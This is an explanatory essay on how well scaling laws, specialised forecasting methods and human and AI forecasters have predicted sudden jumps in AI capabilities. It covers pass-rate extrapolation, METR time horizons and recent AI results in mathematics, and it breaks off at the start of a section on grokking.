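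Taking the natural logarithm of a model's pass rate makes early progress visible. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100 will both probably fail on a single try. But the logarithm rises from −6.9 for the first model to −4.6 for the second, and a forecaster can extend that trend.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published a chart for the third-easiest group. It describes the predictions as very accurate for problems where it could estimate the log pass rate of several smaller models. It could not make that estimate for problems that no small model ever solved, because zero has no logarithm. So OpenAI successfully forecast the growth of an ability that smaller models already had to some degree.

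The same report describes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to use the odds of a bet, not its outcome, to judge whether it was worth taking. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

More attempts can make small models' success rates measurable on some of the harder problems. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports pass rates on two HumanEval problems for six models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On the harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded. The next three succeeded about once in 1,600 attempts, once in 530 and once in 120. An ordinary test would have recorded all six as failures, hiding the 13-fold improvement across the three largest.

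Over the same sizes, the pass rate on the easier problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. A forecaster who averaged the two pass rates would mostly be tracking the easier problem, and would learn very little about when models will solve the harder one. Lower pass rates also take many more attempts to measure. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, researchers need several million attempts to measure the rate.

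### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests have a problem that extra attempts don't fix. A model can become better at predicting the correct answer and still lose the mark. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's output into a mark:

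1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability.
2. Raising e to that power gives the answer's probability among everything the model could have written.
3. Dividing by the total for all the options gives the answer's share.
4. The model gets the mark if the correct answer has the largest share.

For each question, they measured how closely the result of each step correlated with compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2, which turns logarithms into probabilities, didn't change the ranking of models. At step 3, which brings in the wrong options, 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and step 4 weakened the correlation further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

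The table gives invented probabilities for one question, whose correct answer is A. It shows two ways a larger model might turn out.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Share of A | Brier score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50% | 0.34 | Right |
| Large, B rises most | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 40% | 0.62 | Wrong |
| Large, wrong options equal | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 40% | 0.48 | Right |

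Both versions of the large model give A twice the probability that the small model did, so the surprise at the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2. A forecaster could have predicted that fall exactly and still not known whether the model would answer correctly. Even knowing A's share wouldn't have been enough, because that share is 40% in both versions.

The Brier score, which smoothed away some jumps in the mirage paper, also gets worse (higher) in both versions. In the real tests, it did almost nothing to restore the link with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options.

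Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these fluctuations need not cancel out, even over hundreds of questions. Moving probability from C to D doesn't affect the score if the correct answer, A, is far ahead of both, but the model gets the question wrong if D overtakes A. A gain on another question need not offset that loss.

The remedy would be to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, perhaps because a better model learns what kind of answer fits. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues left this forecasting to others. Their explanation also applies only to tests with fixed options, so it can't account for surprises in programming or free-response mathematics.

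### Eighteen tasks out of 46

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often accuracy follows a regular trend that could be used to forecast it from loss. On 18 of the tasks (39%), accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

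Even a regular trend could depend on details that seem unimportant, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. One study compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a different dataset. The RedPajama models did better on a question-answering task at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, one group's models improved steadily, while the other's alternately improved and got worse. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

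The 39% may understate how many abilities are predictable in principle. A task on which performance stays flat and then rises counts as irregular because a straight line doesn't fit it, although an S-curve might fit it well. A trend may also be missing only because the models were too alike. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results but a clear one in the other's, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might overcome the difficulties, as happened with training neural networks.

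Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that much of the trouble comes from going through loss at all. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments, and related accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q. If a small model scores 1%, the formula then gives an S-shaped rise, with scores of 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% for models with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times the compute.

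Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller models, then used it to forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on the GSM8K maths problems. In a comparison with the two-stage method, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points, while the two-stage versions averaged 4.4 and 4.7. They note that the two-stage versions often fitted the small models better. A close fit to models already tested is therefore poor evidence that a forecast will be right.

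These results contradict the 39% figure less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks, used one training recipe, and fitted only models that scored at least five points above chance. They warn that the fits are unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. A forecaster who waits until small models have clearly begun to improve will face fewer surprises, but will miss the start of the rise. The test was also easier to pass than OpenAI's, because researchers who hide the scores of existing large models can still pick the formula that best predicts them. Hiding scores is a fair check, but registering a prediction in advance, as OpenAI did, rules out that choice.

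### Forecasting from models that score zero

If small models fail a task completely, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, whichever formula they use. Several groups have tried to solve this problem by making the task easier in measured steps.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weak models extra training on the task itself. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data moves this starting point further. They describe the shift with the formula

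E = k × (log D)^α + c

where D is the number of training examples, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and k, α and c are constants to fit. Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.10 with 6,000 examples, 2.00 with 600 and 1.90 with 60. Extending the pattern to the six examples in an ordinary prompt gives 1.80. A developer could estimate that threshold before having any model with a loss below 1.90.

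They tried this on four benchmarks, using copies of the OpenLLaMA models saved during training. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In the best cases, they could forecast the start of improvement from models trained with a quarter of the compute, which would give less than a year's warning at the rate the largest training runs have been growing. An error of 0.1 could also matter a lot, since the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was smaller than that, though it was measured on a different text.

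van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model alone and give it part of the answer. They show it the beginning of a worked solution, or a solution with some of the words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, even for models that score almost nothing without help. Hints and compute also trade against each other at a roughly constant rate. If a certain hint is worth as much as 1,000 times more compute, then a small model's score with that hint is a forecast of the score of a model 1,000 times larger without it.

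Researchers tested forecasting on Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They used models with up to 10^20 training operations, and hints from a stronger model, to forecast how a model with 10^23 would do on GSM8K. The larger model solved 25.9% of the problems, within three points of the forecast. An ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families, and with harder tests included, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

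This is the longest accurate extrapolation among the newer methods, but its accuracy depended on the random seeds. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the small models with three seeds and averaged the results. With this averaging, the average error over all their Delphi forecasts with the stronger model was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only the original seeds. Their main results also leave out combinations of models and tests where every model scored zero. So we know the method can forecast how far an ability will rise, but we know much less about how often it would predict an ability that never appears.

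In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) score a model on how well it predicts each next token of an expert's solution, rather than on whether it can solve the problem itself. One measure, for example, is whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely predictions. A model that can't find a solution may still predict the next step when given the steps before it. The researchers combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 scores from a single pass through the solution.

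To test the scores as forecasts, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The typical error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the new method was best on only five of the ten tests, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All the forecasts were for this one model, which has 7 billion parameters, and they did not include accuracy on hard reasoning tests.

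### Learning from other people's training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy instead of choosing a formula. They gave it 9,504 curves, each showing how one model's accuracy on one task changed during training. The network forecasts a new model's accuracy over the last 80% of its training run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

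The method's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using the earlier accuracies, and the rest from looking at separate tokens instead of their average. The forecasts' margins of error were also close to accurate, since ranges that should have contained 80% of the later results contained 77.6%. But the forecasts begin a fifth of the way through training, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to start, and Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks.

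Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 finished models, most of which other people had trained and adapted. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. This boundary is roughly the best score that post-training can achieve at that level of compute. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%.

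Mathematics was the clearest exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on a set of hard maths problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may come from training models of the same size on more data, but a forecast based only on size would have been about 90 points too low in mathematics. The checks between periods covered only levels of compute that both periods shared, so they tested whether the boundary stays the same over time more than whether it extends to larger models.

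### How small can the experiments be?

Researchers have often found that scaling laws disappear in very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of the problem to poor settings, such as a badly chosen learning rate. They fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. A usable law appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

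Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. Only 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Someone who tries a handful of settings on small models could therefore see a sudden improvement at a larger size mostly because the small models had bad settings.

The search is feasible because 65,536 runs at the smallest size use about as much compute as one run with a billion parameters. But long extrapolations are still unreliable, even with thorough tuning. Repeating the fit with different samples of runs gave laws that agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because results from small models contain little information about the floor, F.

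The assumption about the floor could reverse a conclusion. The researchers compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable size. Near the data, putting them before each block's main calculation worked better. In their extrapolations, the other design eventually overtook it if each design had its own floor, but never did if the two shared one. The researchers sensibly relied on the comparison near the data.

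### A test for every ability

Forecasters worried about surprises need to know what information about the task each method requires beforehand, and whether its forecasts stay accurate when developers change how they train their models.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | If training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | A test on which small models already beat chance | With web text alone as training data, maths and code fell to chance |
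| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples for the task | Each law describes one series of models |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions | Tested within model families, not from one recipe to another |
| Proxy scores (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions | Ranked models from six families well, but forecast only one training run |
| Learned predictor (Hu and colleagues) | Scores from the first fifth of the run | Still worked on new data and on a partly recurrent network |
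| Capability boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores from many earlier models | A new recipe shows up as models above the boundary, after their release |
| Tuned small models (Lourie and colleagues, 2026) | Loss, plus a few tests to check that it still tracks ability | Works for new architectures, but new data breaks the link between loss and ability |

None of these methods can reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. The learned predictor comes closest, since Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of the 66 tasks while training it and its forecasts for those were no worse. But somebody still had to write the 13 tests and run them early in each model's training.

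Forecasts also depend on how researchers prompt the model. A scaling law fit to immediate answers would not have included the gains from asking models to work step by step. Reinforcement learning caused a similar break from the trend, so even a good forecast of o3 from pretraining alone would have been much too low.

Methods that need little compute at least let developers track more abilities. A developer with expert solutions to 10,000 varied tasks could calculate proxy scores for all of them on each small model and look for any that start to rise. The developer would then be monitoring some abilities that nobody had expected.

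Forecasting would be hardest at the frontier, because hints and proxy scores need solutions that already exist. When OpenAI's model began to answer open mathematics problems, researchers could not have measured how close its predecessors were by showing them half of the proof. They could have used solved problems of similar difficulty instead, but would have had to guess which ones were similar. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable tests to become harder to build as models improve.

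## How well have forecasters anticipated the jumps?

Human forecasters can combine trends with news about money, hardware and people, and they can estimate when an ability will appear even if no small model shows it yet. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the June 2022 score was 50%, because Google published a new model's results on the day the question closed.

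The forecasters did much better on the other three benchmarks. They were 10 points too low on MMLU, 2 points too low on recognising actions in videos, and 4 points too high on a test with images altered to fool the network. Models were already well above chance on all three. Their large miss came on the test where models had barely started to improve, which is also where the formulas for small models are weakest.

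Forecasters similarly underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal was 2035, and they put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at 2.3%. The experts' figures were 2030 and 8.6%. Christiano and Yudkowsky also finally found something to bet on that year. Christiano put the chance of AI gold by 2025 at 8% or less, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Models reached the gold standard in July 2025. That favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, since he gave the result roughly twice the probability that Christiano did.

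Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers the much larger question of when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the 2023 answers were inconsistent. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Because the date moved by 69 years with the wording, we can learn little from these forecasts about any particular ability.

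### Thirty-two of the top hundred

Few mathematicians had expected models to do so well at the Olympiad so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But Olympiad problems have known answers, so the medals didn't necessarily mean that AI would be good at research.

A year and a half later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year. Ranking by mentions prevents anyone from selecting problems because AI solved them, but it measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is. djbinder also checked whether AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which can be easier to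 search for than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Much of the jump came on one day, 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) adds that the company had set its agents about 4,000 problems and published no data on the ones they failed. The success rate was about 9%. To predict the 372 solutions, a forecaster needed to know both this rate and that somebody would pay for 4,000 attempts. At the same rate, 100 attempts would have produced about nine solutions.

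Some general forecasts were good. In late 2025, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures in the next few years and that a few might be high-profile. Within a year, AI had resolved some high-profile conjectures, though the total so far is in the hundreds, not thousands. When Epoch AI launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, it thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had.

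Forecasters who named a level of difficulty did worse. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from early 2026, Greg Burnham asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to name the hardest problem AI could solve. Litt offered Olympiad gold as a good baseline for what to expect from models. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, open since 1946. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in July. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do, but a fair number of the others seemed to expect AI to keep complementing people.

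On 28 August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Eleven days later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In Schneier and Rafi's defence, mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to each other, and the wave of proofs is much weaker evidence of AI's ability to do those things.

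### A date for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the clearest case because so many people had predicted when it would be proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof language, and several independent programs have checked it.

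The table draws on Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and, for the short story, on Revue21's *Maths et IA*.

| When | Forecaster | Date given | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s | 13 or more |
| September 2026 | Richard Schwartz, a mathematician, in a short story | June 2035 | 8.5 |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | "maybe 2050" | about 23 |
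| November 2026, just before the proof | Metaculus | 2035 | 8 to 9 |

Zvi warns that the Metaculus dates are slightly unfair because many forecasters there don't keep their predictions up to date. Even so, the forecast had moved at least five years in the right direction in four months.

Tao made his forecast 35 days before the announcement and ten days after OpenAI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he never expected to see even that weaker result in his lifetime. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao thought a proof would need both new mathematics and people working with a new kind of AI. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous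 problem*, he had said the proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas.

Tao seems to have been largely right about what the proof would need. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas, one of them new, and then watching Claude extend the combination well beyond what he had worked out. But Tao was wrong to think that existing AI couldn't supply the new mathematics. He knew the problem about as well as anyone, but that wasn't enough to predict what the next model could do.

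Claude was no better at forecasting its own success. It put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and thought that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. If the daily chance stayed constant, it would take about 150 years to reach even odds of a proof. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

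In December 2024, Litt bet Matt Schwartz $200 at even odds that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won about six weeks before the deadline. Despite the loss, Litt had good reason to take those odds, because forecasters thought a proof by then was very unlikely.

After the proof, prediction markets moved about as far in the other direction. In about a week, the price of a bet that somebody will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the most famous open problem in computer science. Zvi calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low. A tenfold change in response to a proof about prime numbers suggests that traders had very little evidence to base a price on before the proof, and perhaps not much more after it.

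### Forecasts that came too early

Most forecasts of famous jumps were too late, but this sample is biased because it includes only abilities that have arrived. It leaves out, for example, a prediction of a household robot for 2024. The fair method is to collect forecasts first and then check what happened, as Steinhardt did. Some of those forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred.

In August 2026, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected AI to prove or solve at least a million conjectures and problems by the end of the year, and thought about 99% of the questions mathematicians were then asking would be settled. With less than a month left, AI has solved hundreds of well-known problems, but most of those questions are still open.

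In July 2026, a writer who posts as Myk published a piece of fiction in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, one day after the actual proof. The same piece has Gödel's theorem overturned in February 2027 by an obvious proof. Another work of fiction, by Richard Schwartz, missed the date of the Riemann proof by more than eight years. Given enough stories with different dates, one will probably be close, so Myk's success is poor evidence of foresight.

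Smooth records of past progress can also mislead. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) shows several such records as they stood in mid-August. People had solved just under two problems a year since 2019 from a well-known list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. Another record covers multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which takes roughly n^ω operations for large n. Mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best proved value of ω. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713 in 2024, and METR found no sign of acceleration.

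Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI's release included an exponent of 2.25, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). That drop is about 50 times as large as all the earlier progress since 2010. Extending the trend from 2010 to 2024 would have put an exponent of 2.25 about 700 years away. The new method isn't yet faster in practice. METR had accurately described the record and was not making a forecast, but the long, steady trend in what people had achieved contained no information about what AI could achieve.

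### How long a task can a model do?

The most widely used aggregate trend in AI forecasting comes from METR as well. Instead of a score out of 100, it gives each model a task length. METR paid programmers to do a range of tasks and timed them, then had models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. We can write it as

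P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how quickly success falls off. The model's task length, or time horizon, is h, at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1 and h is 12 hours, the model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks.

Time horizons put very different models on one scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon has doubled every six or seven months. If that continued, models would do week-long work tasks some time in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028.

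For a while, extrapolating the trend predicted the next value well. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and one more doubling gives about 6 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. That interval includes the trend's prediction, but also almost every other prediction people were making. It spans nearly four doublings, or about two years of progress at the usual rate, so the result is consistent with either an unchanged trend or a huge acceleration.

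The interval became so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. To estimate h, METR has to see where success starts to drop, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which took people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20.

Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it. A more basic problem, according to Lee, is that work lasting months usually involves other people and changing goals, and it can be hard to agree afterwards on whether somebody did it well. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, so a trend in them could continue unchanged while becoming less relevant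 to the work people want to forecast.

### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened. Forecasters had begun to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into task lengths because METR's measurements had become so imprecise. Naam compared the converted figures with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The task lengths in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, were 111 and 114 times too long.

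The conversion gave 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026. According to Naam, that is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal estimates of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Part of the gap may come from the 80% standard. Critics have suggested to Naam that some of the internal tasks are impossible. Suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, and that the curve above applies to the rest, with b equal to 1. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% length falls fourfold, from h/4 to h/16, with no change in the model. With 19.4% impossible, the drop would be 33-fold, and with 20% the model could never meet the standard. So a gap of 33 or 41 times doesn't mean that models are 33 or 41 times less capable than forecasters thought.

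Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. This finding is harder to explain away, because a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every model's figure by the same factor without changing the growth rate. Staff may have been giving models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the growth. Otherwise, the forecast growth was too fast. Naam also notes that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so the comparison leaves out the company that may be furthest ahead.

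Naam published this on 21 November, the day after the Riemann proof. That week, forecasts of everyday research work looked dozens of times too high, while forecasts for the most famous problem in mathematics turned out to be many years too late. Nobody could have predicted both results accurately from a single number for general capability. An aggregate trend is more accurate than forecasts of particular abilities mainly when used to predict the aggregate.

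Other forecasters had just moved in the opposite direction from Naam. On 10 November the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the group's forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

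Nobody will be able to score these revised forecasts for a year or more, but they show how uncertain the earlier ones were. Sentinel had expected to wait about five years, and cut that to about two after a few months of new evidence. The AI Futures Project has returned to roughly the date in its original scenario, whose task lengths Naam had found to be over 100 times too long. Both new forecasts could still be right if AI research depends less on long, messy tasks than on the kind of problem that AI has been solving in mathematics.

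### Reasoning from how hard the task is

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil argued that extending trends is the wrong way to forecast abilities that AI doesn't have yet. He thinks forecasters should instead ask what a task requires and whether AI developers have it. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable once a model can do the task at some minimal level.

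Erdil argues against extrapolation by citing forecasters who assumed future AI would be a better version of whatever existed at the time. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne thought computers could do only what a programmer could write rules for. When deep learning got good at classifying and predicting, a popular book called AI systems "prediction machines", but later systems could write and draw. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, doesn't include programming or mathematics. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024 when he estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that current models could affect by the share worth automating and the likely saving, so his estimate leaves out any task that becomes possible later.

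Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which shows that certain resources are enough:

- about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run
- about 10²⁴ operations to train, over the first 30 years of a life
- the amount of data a person takes in during those years
- a learning algorithm of less than 100 megabytes, since it has to fit in the genome, which evolution found with less than 10⁴⁵ operations.

Developers lack only the algorithm. Erdil assumed that the computation needed to find it was equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10³⁰, roughly the most that developers could have used so far, and 10⁴⁵. He expected total computation to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15, so the chance of success by then was 20%. He halved this to 10% because the model could be wrong, then said the true figure should be significantly higher because developers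 have options that evolution lacked.

The 20% depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which Erdil made because he had no better way to narrow the range. The calculation can't be used to predict which ability comes next, but Erdil makes a separate argument about that. Evolution has had a very long time to perfect seeing and moving but hardly any to perfect scientific reasoning, so people probably don't have especially efficient algorithms for it, and it should be easier for AI to match us at science than at seeing and moving. When Erdil published this, many economists thought that jobs requiring scientific skill would be protected from AI. AI's progress in mathematics since then supports his view.

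Tao also reasoned from the difficulty of the task, and his forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was the furthest out in the table. But he considered how hard it was for people, and mathematicians' failure to prove it for 167 years is excellent evidence of that difficulty. Erdil's method compares a task's difficulty with the resources a machine would have, and for most tasks nobody knows how to do this precisely enough to give a date.

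### AI models as forecasters

If people are bad at this, AI models might do better, since they are trained on far more of the scientific literature than any person has read. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They focused on advances that came after each model's training data ended, and asked the models to predict whether each advance would happen, which approach would make it work, and when.

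The models were good at choosing the approach, with GPT-5.4 picking the right one out of four 79% of the time. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all. Guessing gets 50%, and always answering no would have got 57%. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted that researchers would not show a certain effect of two opioid drugs by December 2025, partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely in any given period, but they published it that month.

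The yes-or-no result may be due as much to the questions as to the models. Wu and colleagues created advances that didn't happen by altering descriptions of real ones, so a model often had to tell a true finding from a slightly changed version of it. GPT-5.4 also did no better than chance on advances from before its training data ended, even though it could have read the answers, so the questions don't cleanly test the ability to forecast.

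Given the same background material, people correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, while GPT-4o, one of the models tested, got 52.5% right. But the people were answering after the events. The researchers told them to skip any advances they recognised, though some people may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of four months to just over two years, depending on the model. The sample exaggerates this because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. It leaves out advances that were delayed past that date, so a forecaster who sensibly allows for delays will look too slow. Wu and colleagues have therefore begun to ask about events still in the future. In one question from April 2026, they asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of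 how well AI agents operate a computer, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted.

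## What has been predicted from a network's mechanism?

None of the forecasters so far looked inside a network. A mechanistic prediction of a jump would start there, and it would need three things:

- a description of the circuit behind the ability, meaning the parts of the network that work together to produce it
- a rule for when training builds that circuit
- a measurement that shows the circuit forming before the test score moves.

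Researchers have come closest to having all three for two very simple abilities: adding numbers on a clock face and continuing a repeated sequence.

### A network that memorises first

Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to fill in tables of such sums and other operations (*Grokking*, 2022). The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn from the examples how the symbols relate.

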